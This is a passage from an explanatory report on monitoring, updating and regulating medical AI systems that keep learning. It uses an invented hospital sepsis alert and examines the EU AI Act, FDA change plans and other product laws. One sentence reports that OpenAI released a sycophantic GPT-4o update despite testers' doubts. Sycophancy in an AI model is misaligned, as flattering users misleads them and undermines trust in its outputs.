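All these methods require complete records, a known starting point and staff who can interpret the results. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found that organisations often lack these. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

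Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has. How people interact with the system made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people interact with these systems. For a sepsis alert, monitoring this interaction would include tracking how many alerts nurses dismiss.

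Several of the reported difficulties would affect the hospital group directly:

- Organisations often lack reliable records of the correct answer, or get them late.
- Participants asked whether anyone had measured a system's performance at the start, and how far it should fall before someone acts.
- Participants weren't sure what to do with the information when a monitor detects something unusual.
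- Logs are often scattered across different parts of the infrastructure, which makes it hard to trace a fault.
- Suppliers release new versions so quickly that customers struggle to check them before use.

User feedback is hard to use in place of measured outcomes. One participant expected people to answer automatic surveys only when they were unhappy. Detailed logs of what users do can expose private information, but summaries that protect privacy may leave out the details needed to explain a failure.

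Cost also discourages monitoring, because human reviewers are expensive. Some participants said suppliers have little reason to build monitoring tools unless customers demand them. Suppliers may also prefer not to publish incidents that make them look bad. The AI Act changes that incentive by requiring monitoring of high-risk systems, but the records are still missing.

The NIST report collects expert views and is not a representative survey. It focuses on generative AI and counts comments and papers, not organisations, so it doesn't show what share of hospitals or companies monitor their systems, or how many failures their monitoring finds.

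### Running two versions in parallel

A hospital can reduce the risk of a new version of an AI system by running it in parallel with the old one. Both versions score every patient, but only the old version's alerts reach the wards. A fault in the new version then harms nobody, as long as running it doesn't slow or disrupt the old one.

Parallel running also needs far fewer patients than a comparison between wards, because both versions process the same cases. Suppose the versions give different results for 5% of sepsis patients, and the provider wants to detect a 3-point loss with the same error rates as before. It would need about 340 sepsis cases, or three and a half weeks of the hospital group's admissions. If half the patients got alerts from the old version and half from the new one, the provider would need about 2,800 cases, which would take almost seven months.

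The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because only the old version's alerts lead to treatment. Suppose each version finds 4,500 of the 5,000 patients who would develop sepsis without early treatment. They both find 4,300 of them, and each finds 200 that the other misses. As in the earlier example, treatment after an alert prevents 40% of cases:

| Invented figures | Would develop sepsis | Recorded sepsis |
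|---|---|---|
| Both versions find | 4,300 | 2,580 |
| Only the old version finds | 200 | 120 |
| Only the new version finds | 200 | 200 |
| Neither finds | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,200 |

In the records, the old version has a sensitivity of 84.4% and the new one 86.9%. The two are equally good, but the new version appears 2.5 points better because some of the patients that only the old version found never developed sepsis. A provider that ignored this effect could accept an update that made the system worse.

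Like the hidden trial at a new hospital, parallel running also can't show how staff would respond to the new version's alerts.

### Releasing in stages and stopping in time

In a staged release, the provider introduces a version at a few sites and expands only if nothing goes wrong. The sepsis alert could go to one hospital for two weeks, then to three, and then to all ten.

One hospital has about 19 sepsis patients in two weeks. If the new version's sensitivity is still 90%, it will miss about two of them. The provider could decide in advance to stop the release if the new version misses five or more. This rule would stop a version with 90% sensitivity 3.5% of the time, one with 80% sensitivity a third of the time, and one with 70% sensitivity 72% of the time. The early stage therefore mainly protects against serious faults. It also limits the harm they cause, because a drop to 70% leads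 to about four additional misses at one hospital in two weeks, compared with 38 at all ten.

A version that works at a hospital with few changes may still fail at a cancer centre or a hospital with a slow laboratory, so the provider should include different kinds of hospital before the final stage. It also needs to record which version produced each score, because otherwise nobody can tell the old version's mistakes from the new one's.

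Some stopping rules don't need confirmed diagnoses. If a hospital has 10,000 admissions a year and the system raises an alert for 23.5% of them, a full day without any alert should happen by chance only about once in four years. Such a day is reason enough to stop using the system immediately and switch to manual scores. A smaller change in the number of alerts might justify a pause while someone investigates.

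People who want a release to succeed can easily explain away a bad result, so the provider should set limits for acceptable results beforehand and name someone who can stop the release without asking the development team. The rules should also allow for judgement. OpenAI, for example, released its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had doubts about it. A rule that paused a release until someone had investigated such doubts might have prevented the release, though it would also delay some harmless updates.

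### Returning to an earlier version

When a release goes wrong, the provider can return to the earlier version, which engineers call a rollback. Besides the old weights, the provider has to restore the matching alert threshold, import software and expected units, or the model may receive inputs it can't process correctly. If the update also changed how the database stores lactate results, the old import software may misread them. The provider should therefore practise rollbacks before it needs one.

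Restoring an earlier version takes time, even with good preparation. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. A hospital would need its fallback during such a delay. Some patients the faulty version missed may already have gone home, so someone has to review recent discharges as well as rescore current patients.

Staff may keep the habits they formed with the faulty version after the hospital restores the old one. If the faulty version raised too many false alerts for a month, nurses may go on dismissing alerts. If it raised too few alerts, doctors may have become used to seeing none. The hospital has to tell staff what went wrong and when, and measure whether they respond to alerts as they did before. Other software may need correction too. If the bed-planning program adjusted to the faulty version's scores, its plans can be wrong after the old version returns.

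The patients may also have changed since the earlier version passed its tests. If the provider withdraws a year-old update, it returns to a model that hasn't adapted to that year's new wards, equipment and treatments. The earlier version is safer only if it performs better on current patients. The provider can check this if it has kept the earlier version running in parallel.

Data from the faulty period remain after an earlier version of the model is restored. Suppose a faulty version lowers sensitivity from 90% to 80% for three months before the hospital notices. Some of the 125 additional patients it misses never get a diagnosis. The restored model doesn't learn from their records, but the provider may use them to train the next version. The provider should mark every record from the affected period and have someone review the diagnoses before using them. Deleting all the records from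 that period would be simpler, but if the fault occurred in winter, the next version would have fewer winter infections to learn from.

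## Why the law struggles with systems that keep learning

A careful provider would test updates, monitor them and prepare for rollbacks even if no law required it. Product law must specify which of these steps are compulsory, but it developed around products that stay the same after sale. An assessor examines one version, and every later unit should match it. A sepsis alert that learns every week at ten hospitals will differ from the assessed version within days.

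### Which systems must control feedback loops

The third subparagraph of Article 15(4) of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Nolte and colleagues take this to mean online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as data arrive. Recital 128 supports this reading because it describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The subparagraph would then not cover a sepsis alert that the provider retrains twice a year, or a locked one, although both can still create feedback loops.

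Spain's supervisor, AESIA, extends the same measures to systems that the provider retrains. Its guide isn't binding, but the practical case for this reading is strong. If the alert misses mild sepsis and so the records show no mild cases, the next model learns the mistake whether it trains that night or in six months. The delay gives the provider time to test the model, but testing it on the same records won't reveal the problem.

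Many of the remedies that AESIA lists, such as replaying old examples, deal with drift and forgetting, but they don't recover outcomes that nobody recorded. In one of AESIA's examples, police officers use a system that flags false crime reports, and when they find that it has made a mistake, they enter the correct answer for later training. But if the system labels a true report as false, officers may never investigate it, and then nobody would enter a correction.

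Locked systems aren't exempt from the rest of the Act. Nolte and colleagues point out that a feedback loop can lower a locked system's accuracy, which Article 15(1) requires to be appropriate and consistent. Article 10 also requires providers to examine their training data, including data used for retraining, for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. On the narrow reading, locked and retrained systems are not subject to the stricter standard in Article 15(4), which is to eliminate the risk or reduce it as far as possible.

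The Act also requires consistent performance but doesn't define "consistent". If consistency were measured by variance over time, a locked alert that stays at 85% sensitivity would score better than a learning one that rises from 85% to 93%. A sensible rule would penalise only declines.

Stored memory is harder to classify than retraining. An agent that saves the lesson "fever after surgery is normal" leaves its parameters unchanged, so it isn't learning online in the technical sense. But it does adapt how it carries out its function, which is the description in Recital 128. The Act sets no dividing line, but a workable one would be whether a saved note changes how the system treats other cases. Yesterday's lactate result, kept to assess the same patient today, is ordinary data. The lesson about fever affects every later surgical patient and can create the kind of feedback loop the Act describes,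 because fewer tests lead to fewer recorded diagnoses.

### What counts as a biased output

The duty concerns "possibly biased outputs", but the Act doesn't define bias. The word could mean discrimination against a group or any systematic error. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, favours the wider meaning, since it lists biases that affect health and safety alongside those that lead to discrimination. Under that meaning, an alert that scores all mild cases too low would be biased even if it treated every group of patients alike. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often study biased outputs in feedback loops as a fairness problem rather than a robustness problem. A provider's robustness team may therefore not know the relevant methods.

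Even with the wider meaning, the subparagraph read literally covers errors that reinforce themselves but not correct predictions that distort later data. In the earlier example, the alert correctly identified 1,800 patients, doctors then prevented their sepsis, and these correct outputs distorted the records for the next model. The word "possibly" and the purpose of the rule give a court some room to include such cases.

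### Proving control before sale

The provider has to show that the alert complies before any customer has used it. But a feedback loop depends partly on the customer's organisation. The provider writes the learning rule, while the hospital's doctors decide whom to treat, which tests to order and what to record.

The strength of the loop depends on those decisions. When treatment prevented 40% of the cases that the alert identified, measured sensitivity fell from 90% to 84.4%. If doctors acted on only half of the alerts, so that treatment prevented 20% of those cases, sensitivity would fall to 87.8%. The provider can simulate many such responses but can't know how a future customer will respond.

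It can, however, prove a limit on what the loop can do. Suppose the alert may adjust only its threshold, between 0.15 and 0.25, and the provider tests both ends of the range on the same past patients:

| Threshold (invented figures) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 93% | 76% |
| 0.20 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 85% |

Raising the threshold can only remove alerts, and lowering it can only add them. However distorted a hospital's records are, sensitivity on these test patients can't fall below 86%, or specificity below 76%. This guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of patient, for whom the alert might do worse at every threshold.

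If all the weights can change, the provider has no such guarantee, because the possible models include one that never raises an alert. The provider has to make learning conditional. For example, the software could test each new version on a fixed set of cases before the wards use it, and stop learning if diagnoses arrive late. The instructions for use could also require the hospital to review a sample of patients who got no alert. An assessor can check before sale that the software enforces its own conditions, but not that the hospital will carry out the reviews.

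### When a change needs a new assessment

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), such a change requires a new assessment, even if the same hospital keeps using the system.

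Article 43(4) makes an exception for pre-determined changes to systems that continue to learn. The provider decides at the initial assessment how the system and its performance may change, and describes this in the technical documentation. In 2026 the European Union left the definition in Article 3(23) unchanged, and the amendment's explanation of the changes to Article 43 mentions only the third paragraph.

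A provider that argues its system doesn't "continue to learn" therefore avoids the duty on feedback loops but gives up the exception for pre-determined changes. It may not need that exception, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes the provider planned, whatever the kind of system.

Suppose the sepsis alert's documentation allows the provider to retrain it twice a year, as long as sensitivity stays at or above 85% and specificity at or above 75% on new cases. It also describes a method for weekly learning at each hospital, with the same limits. Four updates might then fare as follows:

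| Invented update | Planned at the initial assessment? | Effect | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The import software starts checking lactate units | No | Removes a fault and changes nothing else | Probably not substantial |
| The provider retrains the model on recent records | Yes | Sensitivity 91%, specificity 81% | Pre-determined |
| The alert learns weekly at each hospital | The method and limits, but not a fall below them | Sensitivity drops to 75% at hospital 10 | Probably substantial at hospital 10 |
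| The provider offers the alert for children | No | New group of patients | Substantial |

The unit check is ambiguous because a change can "affect" compliance by improving it. If improvements count, every unplanned repair that improves compliance needs a new assessment, which gives providers a reason to delay repairs. Counting only changes that could take the system below a requirement would be more workable. Recital 128 makes that reading harder to support because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example.

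The retrained model is the easiest case if the plan is specific. A plan consisting only of "the provider will retrain the model to improve it" would cover every update without limiting any of them. An assessor could reject such a plan because the Act's Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. But the annex sets no minimum number of test cases and no limit on how much performance may fall.

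Weekly learning causes more trouble. Article 43(4) covers planned changes to both the system and its performance, so describing the learning method is probably not enough. Hospital 10's version has left the planned range and would need a new assessment. But the hospital's records show a sensitivity of 94%, because its doctors rarely record mild sepsis, so neither the hospital nor the provider would know that the system's legal status had changed.

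The exemption for systems already on the market ends when their design changes significantly, a rule that could favour systems that change more. An alert designed to learn weekly could change its weights a hundred times in two years and arguably keep the same design. But the provider of a locked alert might lose the exemption by replacing the model to reverse a decline in performance.

Commission guidelines could settle much of this. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, responsibilities along the supply chain and monitoring after release, according to a list on IPEX, a platform where the EU's parliaments exchange documents. The AI Office, the Commission's AI department, was still working on the substantial modification guidelines in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The draft guidelines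 that the Commission released on 19 May 2026 help companies decide whether a system is high-risk at all, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

### The duty to monitor

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so they can judge whether it still complies. According to Recital 155, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, this monitoring is key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn. Where relevant, it should cover interactions with other AI systems and devices, which could include a kidney alert that changes how doctors treat patients with sepsis.

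The 2026 amendment no longer requires providers to follow a Commission template for their monitoring plans (Mondaq, 2026). Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union made this change so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. However, a hospital with products from five providers may get five different requests for data, and supervisors will find the plans harder to compare.

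Article 72 also doesn't say how large a decline the monitoring has to detect, or how soon. One provider might count complaints once a year, while another reviews 670 confirmed sepsis cases every seven weeks. Both could claim to have a monitoring system, but only the second could reliably detect a three-point fall in sensitivity.

Providers depend on deployers for much of their monitoring data. Article 26 requires a deployer to monitor the system according to its instructions and to inform the provider where relevant. Unless the instructions ask for it, a hospital has no clear duty to pay reviewers to look for sepsis in patients who got no alert. The Act also excludes police forces' sensitive operational data from the provider's monitoring. If that exclusion covered records of whom officers checked, the provider of a high-risk police system couldn't tell whether a person's risk score rose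 because of their behaviour or because officers checked them more often.

It's unclear when this duty starts for medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, a policy tracker entry, gives 2 August 2026 for AI in such products. But the rule that classifies this AI as high-risk, and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check, apply only from 2 August 2028. Either way, the medical device rules require the sepsis alert's provider to monitor the product.

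### Who answers for the loop

AESIA assigns the provider to build dashboards, warnings and a channel for reporting errors. The deployer has to train staff to use them, watch for a decline and report it. But AESIA also says both must ensure that continued training doesn't make the system worse. This shared duty may encourage them to cooperate, but it doesn't determine who is at fault when the alert at hospital 10 learns from incomplete diagnoses.

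The provider chose a learning rule that relies on those diagnoses, and the hospital kept poor records. Article 26 requires a deployer to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. The hospital could answer that doctors write diagnoses to treat patients, not to train software, and that nobody told them how complete the records had to be. Clear instructions would strengthen the provider's position, but a check that stops learning when the recorded sepsis rate suddenly falls would help patients more.

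A deployer that modifies or rebrands a high-risk system may also take on the provider's obligations under Article 25(1), according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's note. If the hospital's data team retrains the alert using its own method and the change is substantial, the hospital becomes responsible for the result. This rule doesn't fit automatic learning well, because the hospital never decided to modify anything and the provider may never have seen the resulting version.

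A third company may also be involved. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a hiring system built on another company's general-purpose model. The provider of the finished system remains responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but it may struggle to get the necessary technical information from the model's developer, both before and after release.

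The same could happen if the sepsis alert used a language model to read nurses' notes. If the model's developer replaced the model overnight, the alert's provider would have to notice the change before deciding whether it was substantial. A contract that fixes the model version would prevent unexpected changes but also delay repairs.

### How other laws treat later learning

#### American medical devices

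In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. A manufacturer that later makes a change according to the plan needs no new submission. The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, recommends three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications. It states whether they happen automatically or by hand, and whether all devices get the same change or each site gets its own.
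- A modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria and release it.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

For the sepsis alert, the plan could permit retraining twice a year and a local threshold at each hospital. A version that failed its test would not be deployed. Planned changes must keep a device within its intended use, so extending the alert to children would probably require a new submission.

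American law also limits one kind of gradual decline. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the new device's manufacturer must compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared, not a later version made under the plan. If the older device has become worse through those changes, its decline therefore doesn't lower the standard for the new one.

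The guidance is much more specific than the AI Act, but its recommendations aren't binding. The number of approved plans is also weak evidence that the approach works, because it only measures how many manufacturers asked for this flexibility and got it. Judging the results would require data on how many updates manufacturers made under the plans, how many candidate versions failed their tests, and how the released versions performed in hospitals.

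#### European medical devices

In Europe, the sepsis alert falls under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. In June 2025, two groups of national authorities, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, published joint guidance on how to apply the two laws together. Manufacturers can keep a single set of technical documentation, and the AI Act's exception for pre-determined changes also applies to medical devices.

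However, the Medical Device Regulation can separately require a notified body to approve a change that could affect a device's safety or performance. A planned retraining might therefore need no new assessment under the AI Act but still need approval under the device rules. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would make pre-planned changes easier, which could reduce this difference.

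The 2026 amendment also lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where product laws protect people equally well. Those articles include the explicit duty on feedback loops, but not Article 43 on new assessments or Article 72 on monitoring. The provider of a sepsis alert could therefore no longer have to meet the duty on feedback loops but still have to monitor the system.

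#### Aviation

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has kept online learning out of its guidance so far. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that learn offline and do not change after approval. A manufacturer can train a new version on data from earlier flights, but that version needs approval before an aircraft uses it.

Freezing the system between approvals keeps the version in flight identical to the tested one, but slows adaptation. This suits functions whose conditions change little between approvals. A frozen sepsis model would still get worse as patients and treatments changed, and doctors' responses would still distort the records.

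Article 15(4) of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft. EU law instead requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The Commission will then have to specify what a duty on systems that "continue to learn" means in aviation, where guidance doesn't yet allow such systems.

#### Machinery

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, an independent body must assess machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" if it performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone comes near. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from the way the behaviour is meant to evolve. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while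 it is learning.

A fence or a separate speed limiter can enforce a limit on a machine's movement whatever the machine has learned. A sepsis alert has no real equivalent, because it does harm by failing to go off, and no physical barrier can make it go off when a patient needs treatment. The closest substitute is the limited threshold range, which gives a guarantee only for patients like those in the test.

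The EU's Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that learned only during development. In 2026, the European Union moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must now add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The articles it must carry over include the one on monitoring but not Article 43, which contains the exception for pre-determined changes. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification, which depends on whether a change creates a new hazard or increases a risk.

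#### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with harm that has already happened. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning. One recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A provider normally escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist at the time of sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A version produced under an approved change plan can still be defective.

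The directive also gives providers a reason to keep old versions. Suppose a patient at hospital 10 gets no alert, develops severe sepsis and sues. An expert needs both sets of weights and the patient's readings to find out whether the original model would have raised an alert. If the provider has overwritten the version that was running that day, it may be unable to show that the alert worked properly. A court can presume a defect if a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

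Claims usually expire ten years after a product's release, and a substantial modification starts a new period. Under the directive, continuous learning can count as one. But where product safety law already has a test for substantial modification, that test applies. A pre-determined change under the AI Act therefore probably wouldn't restart the ten years, even if a decade of small updates had produced a very different model.

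### Approving the update process instead of each version

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, call the choice between locked and adaptive products the "update problem". A regulator that approves only the submitted version gives up much of the benefit of learning. Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment than on planning future changes. They would judge a system by whether it is reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly.

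Some form of process approval seems more practical than approving each version. Ten hospitals whose systems learn weekly would produce 520 versions a year. If an assessor needed only three days for each (an invented figure), the work would occupy about seven people full time for one product. The hospital would often have replaced a version by the time they finished assessing it. Approving each version would also delay urgent repairs.

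An assessor can both read about an update process and test it. Suppose the provider claims that its release test stops at least 95% of versions that lose five points of sensitivity. The assessor could make 60 such versions and submit them without saying which they are. If the process rejects all 60, the claim is well supported, because a process that accepted 5% of such versions would have less than a 5% chance of rejecting all 60. The result applies only to the kinds of fault the assessor thought of and to patients like those in the test.

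Much of the AI Act already regulates processes. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, extracted 87 requirements from Articles 9 to 15. Their four raters judged that only a minority directly addressed AI-specific sources of risk, while most concerned organisation or documentation. This classification depends on their judgement, and several of the researchers work for Siemens, which has to comply with product rules. Still, the finding points to a danger of process approval, since a provider can complete every documented step and release a version that misses more patients.

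#### Weak limits

A plan controls only the aspects of performance it sets limits on. If it sets limits only on overall sensitivity, a provider can follow the plan while the alert gets worse for older patients. An assessor can require separate limits for each group of patients, and can require updates to be compared with a fixed reference version to prevent gradual decline. But a provider has a commercial reason to ask for wide limits, since every failed update costs money.

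Babic and colleagues would rely more on monitoring than on detailed plans, which avoids approving limits that later prove wrong. But monitoring detects a decline only after the alert has missed patients, whereas a test before release protects patients from a sudden fault before it can harm them. The two methods also fail for different reasons, since a release test can use outdated cases and monitoring can use records that the alert has distorted. It makes sense to require both.

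#### Hidden local versions

Doctors can learn little about the version on their ward from a certificate for the update process. If two hospitals' versions score the same patient differently, this conflicts with the aim of treating similar patients similarly. Doctors can't tell from the certificate whether the difference is a justified local adaptation or a fault.

A version register would help by recording each hospital's current version, the date of its last change and its results on a common set of test cases. A supervisor could then notice that the alert at hospital 10 had diverged from those at the other hospitals, even if hospital 10's own figures looked excellent. Someone would have to keep the test cases out of the learning process and up to date.

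#### Divided responsibility

When a regulator approves every version of a system, it makes each release decision. If it instead approves the provider's process for updating the system, the provider makes most of those decisions, and it profits from releasing updates. The deployer has to collect some of the evidence and may not have the staff to do so. If the deployer is a hospital, for example, a bad update can pass because each relied on the other, the provider on the hospital's records and the hospital on the provider's test.

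A law can reduce this risk by assigning each duty to the party that controls the matter. The provider controls the learning rule, the limits and the release test, while the hospital controls the response to alerts and the quality of diagnoses. The law could allow local learning only while the hospital supplies reviewed outcomes, and otherwise require the alert to return to its last tested version. The hospital would then know that poor records would stop local learning, though small hospitals might lose useful updates because they can't afford the reviews.

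Process approval is easiest to defend for changes within narrow, tested limits, such as adjusting a local threshold. It is much harder to defend when all the weights can change at every site, or when the alert gets a new purpose. The FDA roughly follows this division in its plans, approving named modifications in advance but requiring a new submission for a new intended use.

### What better drafting can and can't solve

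The Commission could address several of the AI Act's gaps just by making decisions and publishing them as guidelines. It could explain in a few sentences whether retraining and stored lessons count as continued learning, and whether a repair that improves compliance is a substantial modification. It could also set the minimum contents of a change plan and say which outcomes deployers must report. Guidelines wouldn't bind the courts, but they would give providers and assessors a common starting point. The FDA's guidance shows that a regulator can describe a change plan in useful detail.

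Clearer legal wording can't provide the missing data on outcomes. The law could require hospitals to withhold some alerts at random, despite the risk to patients, or allow estimates that depend on assumptions about how doctors choose whom to treat.

One hospital in the invented group needs about 16 months to collect enough sepsis cases to detect a three-point fall in sensitivity. With weekly learning, its system would go through about 70 versions in that time, so the hospital could not prove that each version was within three points of the last, whatever the law required. Legislators can slow the learning down, which delays adaptation, or limit how much each version may change, which can leave the system less well fitted to local patients. They can also accept evidence from other hospitals in place of local proof, though those hospitals' patients may differ.
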